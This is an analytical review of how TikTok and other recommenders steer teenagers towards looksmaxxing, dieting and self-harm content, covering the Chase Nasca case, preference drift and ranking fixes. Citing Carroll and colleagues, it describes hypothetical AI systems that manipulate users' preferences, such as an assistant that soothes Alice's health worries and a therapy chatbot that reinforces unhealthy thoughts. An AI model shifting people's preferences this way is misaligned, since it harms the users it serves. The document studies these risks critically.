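The most recent test concerns looksmaxxing, an extreme focus on appearance among boys and young men that influencers encourage (Feldscher, 2026, *‘Looksmaxxing,’ focused on optimizing male physical appearance, raises concerns*). It ranges from skincare and exercise to starvation diets, unregulated drugs and deliberate injury to the face. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published a study of it, *The Looks Trap*, in November 2026. The group's researchers registered six TikTok accounts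 as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland, scrolled for two hours, and analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for the study, reports that one account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules, as the researchers interpreted them. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) adds that seven in ten posts in that hour concerned body image or looksmaxxing. Five of the six accounts saw at least one suicide or self-harm post, and three ended up with what the researchers called a rabbit hole of them.

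The most widely quoted result is that suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold between the first hour and the second. But according to the campaign page, the rise came after the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) lists four kinds of video that the accounts paused on and liked: ordinary workouts, general looksmaxxing, harmful practices such as starvation diets, and suicide and self-harm. The 19-fold rise therefore reflects both the recommender's response and a change in which videos the accounts engaged with.

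The 19-fold rise in self-harm posts also probably started from a low base. Antipov (2026) reports in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром* that dangerous looksmaxxing recommendations only tripled over the same period. If an account saw two self-harm posts in the first hour, a 19-fold rise would mean 38 in the second, out of more than 500 posts. That would still be alarming for a 13-year-old, but we can't work out the share of self-harm posts in the feed from the 19-fold figure alone.

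The early results are better evidence that an interest in appearance can lead to self-harm content. An account can't like a self-harm video until TikTok has shown it one, so earlier likes for self-harm videos can't explain the first one each account saw. This resembles the "bridge" in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations, where ordinary items raise the scores of harmful ones the user has never seen. But TikTok could also have shown the video by chance or because it was popular. To separate these explanations, researchers would need matching accounts that engaged only with an unrelated subject, such as football.

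The researchers also counted a rule-breaking post every 29 seconds, a rate that depends on how fast they scrolled. Six accounts running for two hours each would have averaged about six seconds per post. A boy who watched each clip for 20 seconds would see a rule-breaking one about every 80 seconds if the proportion stayed at one in four. The figure also can't be compared with the 39 seconds in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier study, *Deadly by Design* (2022), because that study counted all content about body image and mental health.

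TikTok replied that the experiment did not reflect how real teenagers use the app, and that six accounts can't represent them all. It also pointed to safety settings on teenagers' accounts and keyword filters for parents. The reliability of its safety features is disputed, and the Otago Daily Times' *Ghost in the machine?* (2026) reports a claim that one of them was a "placebo".

TikTok's objection is valid about how common such feeds are. It is much weaker about vulnerable users, because an anxious boy might pause on videos that match his fears. The study tests what TikTok shows someone who behaves this way, and the results were broadly the same for five of the six accounts.

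Creators also have reasons to supply this material. Fortune (2024) interviewed a 19-year-old looksmaxxing creator, Latham, who said that his negative posts drew far more views than his positive ones. He insulted viewers' looks and sold them products, mostly through TikTok's shop. He said negativity works "because so many guys are insecure". A recommender that optimizes for watch time would reward him for reaching insecure viewers, whether or not his advice helped them.

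### Chase Nasca and the safeguard TikTok withheld

The most detailed record of one vulnerable person's feed is a confidential 14-page review that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Carville, 2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, describes the review. It concerns Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State with no history of mental health problems, who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok does not normally examine individual viewing histories, and did so only after Businessweek asked about him.

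The review covered 7,563 videos from his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. It placed 73% of them in a group that did not break TikTok's rules but had themes that included mental health struggles, suicide awareness, survivors' accounts, loneliness and breakups. Almost 10% more broke the rules. The review concluded that his account had fallen into a "filter bubble" of repetitive content about suicide, self-harm and depression, particularly as his death approached.

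Many of Nasca's searches were about sport and comedy, but he also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and the review considered those searches a likely trigger for the recommendations. The day before he died, he spent more than five hours on TikTok and searched for posts about suicide. A friend said that Nasca had once sent him funny videos, but around late January began sending posts about suicide instead. A year after his death, his mother found that TikTok was still recommending suicide content to his account.

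By then, TikTok had built a safeguard against this kind of repetition. In December 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to interrupt runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which could be "problematic if viewed in clusters". By early 2022 the safeguard was running for 90% of US users. TikTok kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, without it as a control group. It randomly assigned Nasca's account to this group on 25 January 2022, and according to the review, the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

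Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, dates both the change and the decision to withhold it to 2021, and says the test ran for up to a year. Bloomberg's report also dates the change to 2021 but puts the rollout to 90% of users in early 2022, and TikTok calls it a 2022 test. Most likely, TikTok developed the safeguard in 2021 and ran this comparison in 2022. The figure of up to a year probably comes from the review's recommendation to cut the time each user spends in such a test "from a half year/full year to 7 days". The test's start and end dates are not public.

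The control group, which did not receive the new protection, included minors. The review explained this decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core measures. It recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1%. An update to the review warned that even a group one tenth the size left at least 1.8 million US users without the protection. A former team leader in TikTok's safety department told Businessweek that such tests are common, but that this control group was much too large and should have excluded minors and dangerous content.

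TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes worked as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. It also said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". In May 2023, two months after the review, it told Congress that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to die by suicide. In a letter of 19 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved" and asked for the full review and the test's results. TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026).

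The case is strong evidence that TikTok's recommender could fill a teenager's feed with videos about despair, and that the company knew enough about the risk to build a safeguard. It can't establish that the feed caused his death. His distress may have led him to the videos, the videos may have deepened it, or both. We can't know what his feed would have contained with the safeguard on, and most of the videos were kinds that TikTok allowed. We also don't know how common such videos were in the feeds of other 16-year-olds, many of whom also watch videos about breakups.

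A control group this large would also include many suicides even if its feeds had no effect. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, a group of 15 million would have about 1,500 such deaths. Some of those people would have watched sad videos beforehand because they were unhappy, and someone looking back at a single death couldn't distinguish such a case from one that the feed helped to cause.

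### From seeing to self-injury

Most of the evidence above concerns what feeds contain, and exposure does not always lead to injury. A person might see a self-harm video and swipe past it, watch it and feel worse for an hour, or watch it and later hurt themselves. Many exposures may produce few injuries.

*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed more than 5,000 people. About 83% had seen self-harm content on social media without searching for it. Around 35% said that seeing or sharing such content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. This fits the idea that the same feed can be much more dangerous when a user is already feeling low. About three quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had hurt themselves more severely because of what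 they saw.

That last figure doesn't apply to teenagers in general, because about 95% of the respondents had a history of self-harm. They were also judging the causes of their own past actions, which is difficult even for recent events. A national survey, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, included people without such a history. About half of its respondents had seen this kind of content, and for most of them it worsened their mood. A minority reported that it led to further self-harm, and some of these used methods similar to those they had seen. Together, the surveys make it likely that some people are injured who otherwise would not have been, but they can't show how many.

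Social media also gives some people support they may not find elsewhere. In the Australian survey, young people used it to seek help with self-harm or suicidal feelings more than adults did. Bye, Dutta and colleagues studied images that young psychiatric patients in the UK had posted before and after harming themselves. The Medical Research Foundation, which helped fund the study, reports that the research found possible benefits as well as risks. King's College London adds that the patients may have withdrawn from social media on the day they harmed themselves, and that signs of distress in their posts were often indirect. Because the study examined what patients posted, it can't show that the recommendations they received helped them.

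Removing everything about self-harm would therefore harm some users. In the larger survey, about 90% of people who had posts removed by platforms said the removal was harmful or very harmful to them at the time. A survivor's account of recovery may comfort one viewer and upset another, and watch time doesn't show which happened. Even in Nasca's feed, the 73% of videos that TikTok allowed included survivors' accounts and suicide awareness, which could help someone who saw a few of them among other videos.

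### What TikTok's test could reveal

TikTok withheld the safeguard from a randomly assigned control group, so differences between the two groups should come from the safeguard and not from who was unhappy to begin with. This subject otherwise lacks that kind of evidence. The test was also much larger and probably longer than any outside experiment on feeds. The senators have asked for the test's dates, the measures TikTok used, the number of minors in each group and any differences between the groups.

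The results should at least show whether the safeguard reduced repetitive exposure. Averages across all users could again hide a large effect on a few people, so TikTok would need to report separately on users who watched a lot of this content before the test began. Grouping users by what they watched afterwards would be misleading, because the safeguard could have changed that.

The results could also show whether safety conflicted with engagement. If people with the safeguard used TikTok just as much as those without it, the company gained no engagement by withholding it for so long. If they used TikTok less, the company had a commercial reason to weaken the safeguard, although it had already given it to 90% of its users.

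Injury would be harder to measure, because TikTok does not usually learn that a user has been hurt. Searches about suicide or visits to TikTok's help pages would be imperfect substitutes. Researchers could in principle match accounts with death records, under strict privacy rules. At the invented rate of 10 deaths per 100,000, if a year without the safeguard raised the risk by 10%, the control group would have about 150 extra deaths. That is about three and a half times the difference that chance alone would typically produce, so the comparison should detect it. A 2% rise would mean about 30 extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

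Even a clear finding of no difference could mean either that repetitive feeds do little harm or that the safeguard did little to change them. The exposure figures would help distinguish these explanations, so TikTok would have to release both sets of results.

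## Why do users miss gradual drift, and does their later approval count?

TikTok can compare millions of users who have a safeguard with millions who don't, but a single user can only compare her feed with her memory of what it used to contain. If the feed changes slowly, she may not notice, and if her tastes change with it, she may come to like the result.

One reason users miss gradual drift is that each step can be too small to notice, as in Jiang and colleagues' model. But small steps explain only why the runner misses the change from one day to the next. She could still notice the drift by comparing her June feed with her January feed, unless her standard of comparison had also shifted.

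### A standard that moves with the feed

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. In similar experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge ambiguous research proposals unethical when unethical proposals became rare.

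As a feed drifts towards extreme material, extreme clips become more common. Levari and colleagues tested a rise only with dots. As blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the in-between ones blue, the opposite of what happened when blue dots became rarer. If people judge clips in the same way, a clip about skipping meals that looked extreme to the runner in January may look ordinary in June. Suppose such clips rise from 10% of her feed to 40%, but by June only half of them still look extreme to her. The share would then seem to her to have risen only to 20%.

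However, the direction of the effect depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a scene for a target are less likely to count an ambiguous item as one when targets are rare. Scrolling through a feed isn't quite like either task.

Experiments on body size are closer to the runner's case. In *Visual body size norms and the under‐detection of overweight and obesity*, people looked at pictures of women and then judged the weight of an overweight woman. Of those who had seen women with obesity, 43% underestimated her weight, compared with 13% of those who had seen women of normal weight. Seeing thin bodies has the opposite effect. *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* reports that women who had repeatedly viewed underweight bodies then rated about six more images as overweight, and about six fewer as underweight,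 than a comparison group did. Exposure can also change how women see themselves. In *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, young women who spent 15 minutes looking at pictures of underweight bodies then saw their own bodies as larger, and were less satisfied with them, than women who had looked at heavier bodies.

A test that changed the mix gradually gave weaker results. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments*, asked 419 women to classify 800 computer-generated bodies. For about half the women, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%, and these women became more likely to call an average body overweight. Their judgements of their own bodies did not reliably change. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, reran the main test with 201 women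 and found no significant effect.

This failure is only weak evidence against the effect, because both experiments rarely showed the bodies that people found hardest to classify. According to Clearer Thinking, these were among the bodies that the design counted as overweight, which made up only 6% of the later trials. About five of the 30 images in that group were in the ambiguous range, so if the software chose evenly among the 30, an ambiguous body appeared about once in 100 trials.

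These shifts may not last long. In *The Importance of Perceptual Experience in the Esthetic Appreciation of the Body*, the effect of viewing extreme bodies for eight minutes tended to fade while people spent ten minutes rating a balanced set of pictures. Someone who leaves the app and looks at ordinary people might therefore recover their old standard quickly, but a teenager who returns to the same feed many times a day might not.

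### The feed nobody sees

Users also have nothing to compare their feed with. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know Facebook left out some of their friends' posts. They thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely, and some thought their friends had chosen to exclude them. The researchers then showed each person two columns, one with every post by their friends and one with only those Facebook had selected. Many were surprised and angry, especially when posts by close friends or family were missing.

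Twelve of the 15 who already knew had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared much more often than others. That clue is weaker in a feed of videos from strangers, because nobody expects to see a particular stranger.

Awareness of ranking may be higher now, but later surveys still found large gaps. In a Pew Research Center survey (Meyer, 2018), 53% of American adults on Facebook said they didn't understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence recommendations. In a Swiss survey by IKMZ, the University of Zurich's communication department, 66% of internet users felt they saw content similar to what they had looked at before. *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, by Gran, Booth and Bucher, sorted Norwegians into six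 groups, from the unaware to the critical, and found that awareness varied with demographic background. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* treats this literature as evidence of uneven understanding rather than general ignorance.

People can know that software ranks their feeds without knowing how the ranking affects them. In *The Ranking Effect*, participants favoured posts near the top of the list, though they may not have realised that position influenced them. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, most participants noticed no change in X, although the reordered feed had slightly changed their feelings about the opposing political party.

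*Emotional and Psychosocial Correlates of Problematic Social Media Use Among Adults* asked people directly about this influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 2.99 that they felt trapped in an echo chamber, 2.31 that algorithms affected their emotions, and 2.00 that they were concerned about manipulation. We can't tell whether they were right, because the survey didn't separately measure how algorithms affected them.

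### Choices that feel like one's own

A user who notices that she watches more dieting clips can still attribute the change entirely to her own interests, because she watched them herself. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people answered each question before seeing the network's answer, and even these first answers became more biased. An influence can therefore affect judgements people make by themselves.

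Feeling in control may strengthen this impression. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the young adults most satisfied with their news feeds also saw themselves as in control of them. One wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". This is partly true, since clicks do change recommendations. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that behaviour also shapes preferences, so a recommender that influences what people click on can change what they want. When Eslami and colleagues contacted their participants again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before. Knowing about the ranking had made people feel more in control, but that feeling is not evidence that they had more control.

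None of these studies compared people's accounts of how their feeds had changed over several months with a record of the changes. They show several ways users could miss drift, but not how often they do. Some people clearly do notice, including some who try to train their feeds.

### How researchers could measure drift

The simplest method is to ask the same people the same questions every few months. Ideally, every survey would include the same clips, and people would rate how extreme each one is and say whether they want more like it. If the runner rates a clip 8 out of 10 for strictness in January and 5 in June, her standard has changed, since the clip is the same. A question such as "Is your feed extreme?" is unreliable, because the answer could stay the same while both the feed and the user's standard moved. Researchers who rate clips themselves need a balanced mix, since weeks of extreme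 material could shift their standards too.

Donated viewing histories can show what changed in the feed, provided they include the videos people skipped. Stray and colleagues suggest measuring engagement as the chance that someone watches an offered video for at least two minutes, given where it appeared and how extreme it was. This separates changes in what the feed offers from changes in how the user responds. Suppose the runner gets five dieting clips in January and finishes one. If she gets 30 in June and finishes six, her viewing has grown sixfold, but she still finishes one in five, so the feed changed and she may not have. If she finishes 15, she has also become more responsive. Researchers would still need a survey to find out whether she wants the clips or merely finds them hard to stop watching.

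Neither method shows what would have happened with another feed. Many girls become more worried about their weight between 13 and 15 whatever they watch. To separate the feed's effect from such changes, researchers can give a randomly chosen control group a less personalised feed for a long period. If interest in dieting rises by 12 points among users with the normal feed and by 9 in the control group, personalisation accounts for about 3 points. Researchers would have to keep surveying people who quit the app, because those the feed upset most might leave first. The control group should also keep every safety feature, unlike the one in TikTok's test.

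### If she now likes the feed

Suppose a 14-year-old who watches running videos would hate a feed full of clips about eating almost nothing. Two years later, she looks for such clips and says her feed has never been better. Suppose also that recommendations caused most of this change, though that would be hard to prove in a real case. Has the feed harmed her?

If satisfaction is all that matters, users who come to approve of what they have drifted into seem to have lost nothing. The social theorist Jon Elster challenges this view in *Sour grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If he never gets them, a count of satisfied wants shows no loss, because he no longer wants them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they think they can have. He asks why wants should decide what is just if they come from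 a process that "preempts the choice".

Unlike the fox, who stops wanting what he can't have, the teenager starts wanting what the app shows her. But Elster's doubt applies to both. Users' approval is poor evidence in favour of a feed if they would eventually have approved of almost any feed, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where repetition alone can turn a slight liking into a strong one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the problem into mathematics. The paper extends the Markov decision process so that the user's way of evaluating things, θ, can change, and the system's actions can change it. The value of a series of recommendations a₀, a₁, … is then

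value = Σ R_θ(a_t)

where R_θ is how the user rates a recommendation when in state θ. Somebody has to choose which θ to use. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but one exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. Ten exposures are worth −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by his final ones. If each exposure counts as he rates it at the time, they are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

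Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making the choice. Each either allows influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option. The main alternatives lead to different conclusions about the teenager.

| Standard | Her dieting feed | What the platform may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Bad | Refuse the clips she now asks for | Serve new tastes she would once have disliked, including good ones |
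| Later preferences | Good | Change her in any way she ends up liking | Keep refusing her the clips if she never comes round |
| Reflective preferences | Probably bad | Change her in ways she would endorse if she understood them | Serve cravings she wishes she didn't have |
| Welfare | Bad if it damages her health | Override what she wants | Serve harmful clips, however much she likes them |

**Earlier preferences** protect her only because she started out healthy. When a user starts out unhealthy, relying on his earlier preferences causes what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". For example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the start. Earlier preferences can also be mistaken. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

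**Later preferences** give the platform the most freedom. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. They also prove a more general result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the changed person's average reward is higher than the best the original person could get, a system that adds up the person's ratings at each moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. The original person's objections lower the total only for a limited time, so enough later approval will always outweigh them.

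**Reflective preferences**, meaning what people think of their own preferences, come closest to what people usually mean by respecting someone's choices. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender needs to know them. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. Someone else may dislike mushrooms but want to like them, and welcome a feed that changed her taste. People also care how their tastes change, and may accept a change they chose but resent one that somebody else engineered. Penalties on induced shifts miss these distinctions because they compare a user's tastes with a baseline, regardless of which changes the user welcomes.

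Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could explain how an item is likely to change a user and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. But recommenders can't yet predict such changes reliably, and Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could also manipulate people's views of their own preferences. They note that a chronic illness can change those views too. An eating disorder, for example, might make the teenager both want the clips and feel glad that she wants them.

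*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection wishes she were more obedient. Her reluctance seems to be more her own than that wish. Colburn therefore asks how a preference arose as well as whether the person endorses it. He objects to "covert" influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. For example, cinema-goers who want ice cream because of a subliminal advertisement can't give the advertisement as their reason.

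The test for the teenager is whether she would still want the clips if she understood that the app had made them seem normal by repeating them. If she would not, the desire was never fully hers. Still wanting them would not show that the clips were good for her, because Colburn says the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is enough.

**Welfare** is the clearest standard here, because malnutrition damages her body whatever she thinks of it. But somebody has to decide what counts as welfare, and outside medicine people disagree. A platform that could override users' wishes for their own good might also try to steer them away from a religion or a political cause. The standard even allows the platform to steer her secretly, if that makes her healthier.

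To avoid choosing between these selves, Carroll and colleagues propose "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every version of the person the system could bring about rate its behaviour at least as highly as having no system. This protects the 14-year-old, who would object to the dieting feed. But it could stop the platform from helping her later, because at 16 she might object to losing the clips. It's also unclear whether "no system" would mean a chronological feed or no app at all.

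Her later approval is only weak evidence in this case. It is the one judgement in the feed's favour, and also the one the feed could most easily have produced. It would count for more if it lasted through some weeks away from the app and if she knew how her feed had changed. Approval is also much more convincing when little is at stake. If she had instead come to enjoy celebrity gossip that once bored her, her earlier self might object, but it would be hard to say that anything bad had happened to her.

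### School, friends and art

Defenders of recommenders can reply that people's tastes often change without their noticing, and usually for the better. A teacher who gets a class to love poetry works in small steps and changes the pupils' standards, and no pupil knows who she would have become with a different teacher. Friends and novels change people in much the same way. If unnoticed change were harmful in itself, much of growing up would be harmful too.

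Colburn accepts that people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence can be the whole purpose of education or therapy, and that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. If the system were introducing him to opera, few people would favor his original preferences over his new ones. So the mathematics alone can't distinguish good influence from bad.

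Consent doesn't distinguish schooling from a feed either, since children rarely choose to go to school. But schooling has other safeguards, because parents and inspectors can see the curriculum and teachers can usually tell pupils what they are trying to do without making it less effective. Nobody plans or reviews the sequence of clips that one teenager sees, and the system that picks them is mostly designed to increase engagement. This difference is one of degree, though, because novelists also want to keep their readers, and people can learn skills such as chess from a feed.

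The reply therefore refutes the claim that recommenders wrong people simply by changing their tastes. But it doesn't excuse the dieting feed, because a friend who gradually talked the teenager into barely eating would also have harmed her, even if she was grateful.

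## Which changes to a recommender or its controls weaken the loop?

A platform can weaken the loop behind the teenager's dieting feed at several points. It can show her fewer items of a certain kind, learn more slowly from what she does, change the goal that the ranking serves, or give her controls to adjust the feed herself. Facebook has tested the first of these changes on real users, while most research on changing how recommenders learn or what goals they serve relies on simulations.

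### Facebook's demotion experiment

Demotion lowers an item's ranking score without removing the item. Kalimeris and colleagues tested it in Facebook's video recommender on videos with borderline nudity. These videos were mild and within Facebook's rules, but the researchers thought they could become a problem for people who saw them repeatedly.

A classifier, software that sorts items into categories, estimated how likely each video was to contain borderline nudity. Users qualified for the experiment if such videos averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. During the three-week experiment, the system multiplied these videos' scores by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 users, so a video that would have scored 2.0 scored 0.2 and ranked below an ordinary video that scored 0.3. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

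The treatment and control groups began with about the same exposure to borderline nudity, and the treatment group then saw progressively less of it than the control group. The treatment group's overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

A fixed multiplier by itself should cause a sudden drop in exposure, so the growing gap suggests that the loop had started to run in reverse, with fewer showings leading to fewer clicks and then fewer recommendations. But the gap could also have grown because people returned to the app on different days. Restoring the full scores at the end would have shown whether the loop had weakened or the multiplier was only masking it, but the paper reports no such test.

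The rise in interactions is weak evidence that a recommender can be made safer without reducing engagement. The paper gives no margin of error for the rise and doesn't report watch time. People may hesitate to like near-nudity when friends can see their likes, so replacing those videos could increase likes even if people watched less. The researchers also didn't ask users which feed they preferred.

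The experiment is weak evidence about self-harm or extreme dieting content. Viewers may not miss mildly sexual videos, but people in distress may search for what the feed no longer shows them. The 25% threshold would also be far too high for such content, because in Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram, "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up only 10.5% of what the most affected group saw.

Demotion also works only on items that the classifier recognises. Meta's filters missed 98.5% of the sensitive material in that study. With filters like these, cutting exposure to the recognised material by 90% would reduce total exposure by only about 1.4%. A classifier built for this purpose should do better.

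### Learning more slowly

In simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues tried changing the learning rule instead. One version starts with a learning rate of 1 and lowers it to 1/2 after 20 steps, 1/3 after 40 and 1/11 after 200. Another slows learning most on the features where the user's interest is already strong. Slower learning kept feeds more varied. The researchers used a multiplier on Facebook's live system because they considered it infeasible to change the learning rate there.

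Slower learning delays the drift but does not remove its cause. The proof that the user vector gets longer at every step holds for any learning rate. A recommender that learns slowly also takes longer to adjust when someone loses interest, so a runner who began skipping dieting clips would keep getting them for longer. Random exploration is not a dependable substitute, because a small amount can speed up the drift.

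### Putting harm into the objective

A platform could also count harm against the recommender's score. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) show in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* that this can have no effect if the system assumes that users' tastes stay fixed.

In their model, a perfect filter keeps harmful items out of the recommendations. The user either accepts a recommendation or goes looking for something herself, and harmful items are among the things she can find. An item's appeal is e^(u · v), where *u* is her taste vector and *v* is the item's vector. If *S* is the total appeal of the recommended items, then

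chance of a click: p = S / (S + c)

chance of harm = (1 − p) × h

The constant *c* sets how readily she turns down recommendations, and *h* is the harmful items' share of the total appeal of everything available. The platform maximises clicks minus harm, with a weight λ on harm:

p − λ(1 − p)h

If her tastes are fixed, *h* is a constant, and the recommender can prevent harm only by keeping her from looking elsewhere. The objective then equals (1 + λh)p − λh, which rises with *p* however large λ is. The best ranking is therefore the one that gets the most clicks, just as it would be without the penalty.

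This result depends on the perfect filter. If harmful clips could appear in the feed, a penalty would lower their ranking even if users' tastes stayed fixed, so the theorem isn't an argument against demotion.

The result changes in the full model, where the user's taste shifts part of the way towards each item she chooses while her initial taste pulls it back. Recommendations then affect *h* as well as *p*. Suppose the runner clicks on meal-plan clips 80% of the time, but a feed of them raises *h* to 0.4. Her chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If she instead gets a feed of stretching tutorials, she clicks 75% of the time and *h* stays at 0.08, so her chance of harm is 0.25 × 0.08 = 2%. The tutorials get fewer clicks but score higher on the objective when λ is above about 0.83.

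Engineers often solve problems with two linked unknowns by alternating optimisation, which means holding one fixed while solving for the other and then swapping. Here, the method finds the best ranking for the user's current taste, works out where her taste would settle under that ranking, and repeats. But it treats her taste as fixed whenever it chooses a ranking, so the penalty again has no effect on the choice. It can end up with meal plans even when λ is 1,000, although they then score 0.8 − 80 = −79.2 and tutorials score 0.75 − 20 = −19.25.

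Chee and colleagues prove that the method's result can fall short of the best one by any amount. The shortfall is unlimited only if the weight on harm is unlimited, because the extra chance of harm can never exceed 100%.

Their own method uses gradients. It makes repeated small changes to the probability of recommending each item, in the direction that most improves the objective. For each change it counts two effects:

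total effect = direct effect + (shift in settled taste × effect of taste on the objective)

No formula gives the settled taste directly, but it must satisfy u = F(π, u), where π is the recommendation policy and F combines the pull of her initial taste with that of the items she chooses. With a single taste dimension, differentiating both sides gives

du/dπ = (∂F/∂π) / (1 − ∂F/∂u)

The denominator accounts for the feedback loop. If a shift of 1 in her taste leads, through her choices, to a further pull of 0.5, the denominator is 0.5 and the loop doubles the effect of any change in the ranking. With more dimensions, matrices replace these numbers.

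The method depends on users' tastes settling at a single point. Chee and colleagues prove that they do if the item vectors are short enough. Rescaling the vectors can't always satisfy this condition, as the paper claims, because keeping the scores the same means lengthening the user's initial vector, which also lowers the limit on the item vectors' length. With the settings of their experiment, the condition would hold only for someone who began almost indifferent between all the films. Tastes did settle in the simulations they report, so this error weakens the theoretical guarantee more than the simulation results.

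The experiment used MovieLens ratings to set users' initial tastes, then simulated their choices and how their tastes changed. It covered five genres, with 100 films and 100 users in each, and the recommender suggested one film at a time. A film counted as harmful if its IMDb parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or drugs. The table shows two of the genres, with λ = 100.

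| Ranking method | Clicks, sci-fi | Harm, sci-fi | Clicks, fantasy | Harm, fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 3.7% | 64.9% | 3.4% |
| Alternating | 74.2% | 5.5% | 66.2% | 3.4% |
| Most clicks for initial taste | 74.9% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 4.0% |
| Random | 38.5% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 8.2% |

In science fiction, the gradient method improved the objective by 77% over random recommendations, which is the paper's headline figure, and by about 37% over the ranking that gets the most clicks for users' initial tastes. In fantasy, it did barely better on the objective than alternating optimisation and got fewer clicks, although the paper says the gradient method got more clicks and caused less harm than its competitors in every genre.

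The gradient method can both raise clicks and reduce harm because it picks films that users come to like and that differ from the harmful ones. It therefore works partly by changing what users want, which the penalties on induced preference shifts described earlier try to prevent. Moving the runner from meal plans to tutorials would probably be good for her, but a platform that could do this could also shift her tastes towards other content. The platform would need to know how strongly each kind of item changes users' tastes, which is hard to measure on a real service.

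### Adjusting the feed in a crisis

The same clip can be harmless to one viewer and dangerous to another. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a scoring rule called RankAid that gets stricter as a user's suicide risk rises:

new score = interest − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort

Here *v* is the user's vulnerability, from 0 for stable to 1 for an extreme crisis. Risk and comfort are the item's ratings, each from 0 to 1, α and β set how strongly the score is adjusted, and scores can't go below zero. In the main test, α and β were both 0.2, and a language model rated 3,882 films from their titles, genres and plot summaries.

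The language model gave the thriller *Copycat* a risk of 0.7 and a comfort value of 0.3. It gave *Toy Story* a risk of 0.05 and a comfort value of 0.85. If a user's predicted interest is 0.8 in *Copycat* and 0.6 in *Toy Story*, *Copycat* still ranks first at a vulnerability of 0.5, with a score of 0.76 to 0.68. At a vulnerability of 1, *Toy Story* ranks first, with a score of 0.76 to 0.72.

As simulated vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, and the share of comforting ones rose from 53% to 97%. Accuracy, measured by how well the top of the list matched users' own ratings, fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues describe this loss as slight.

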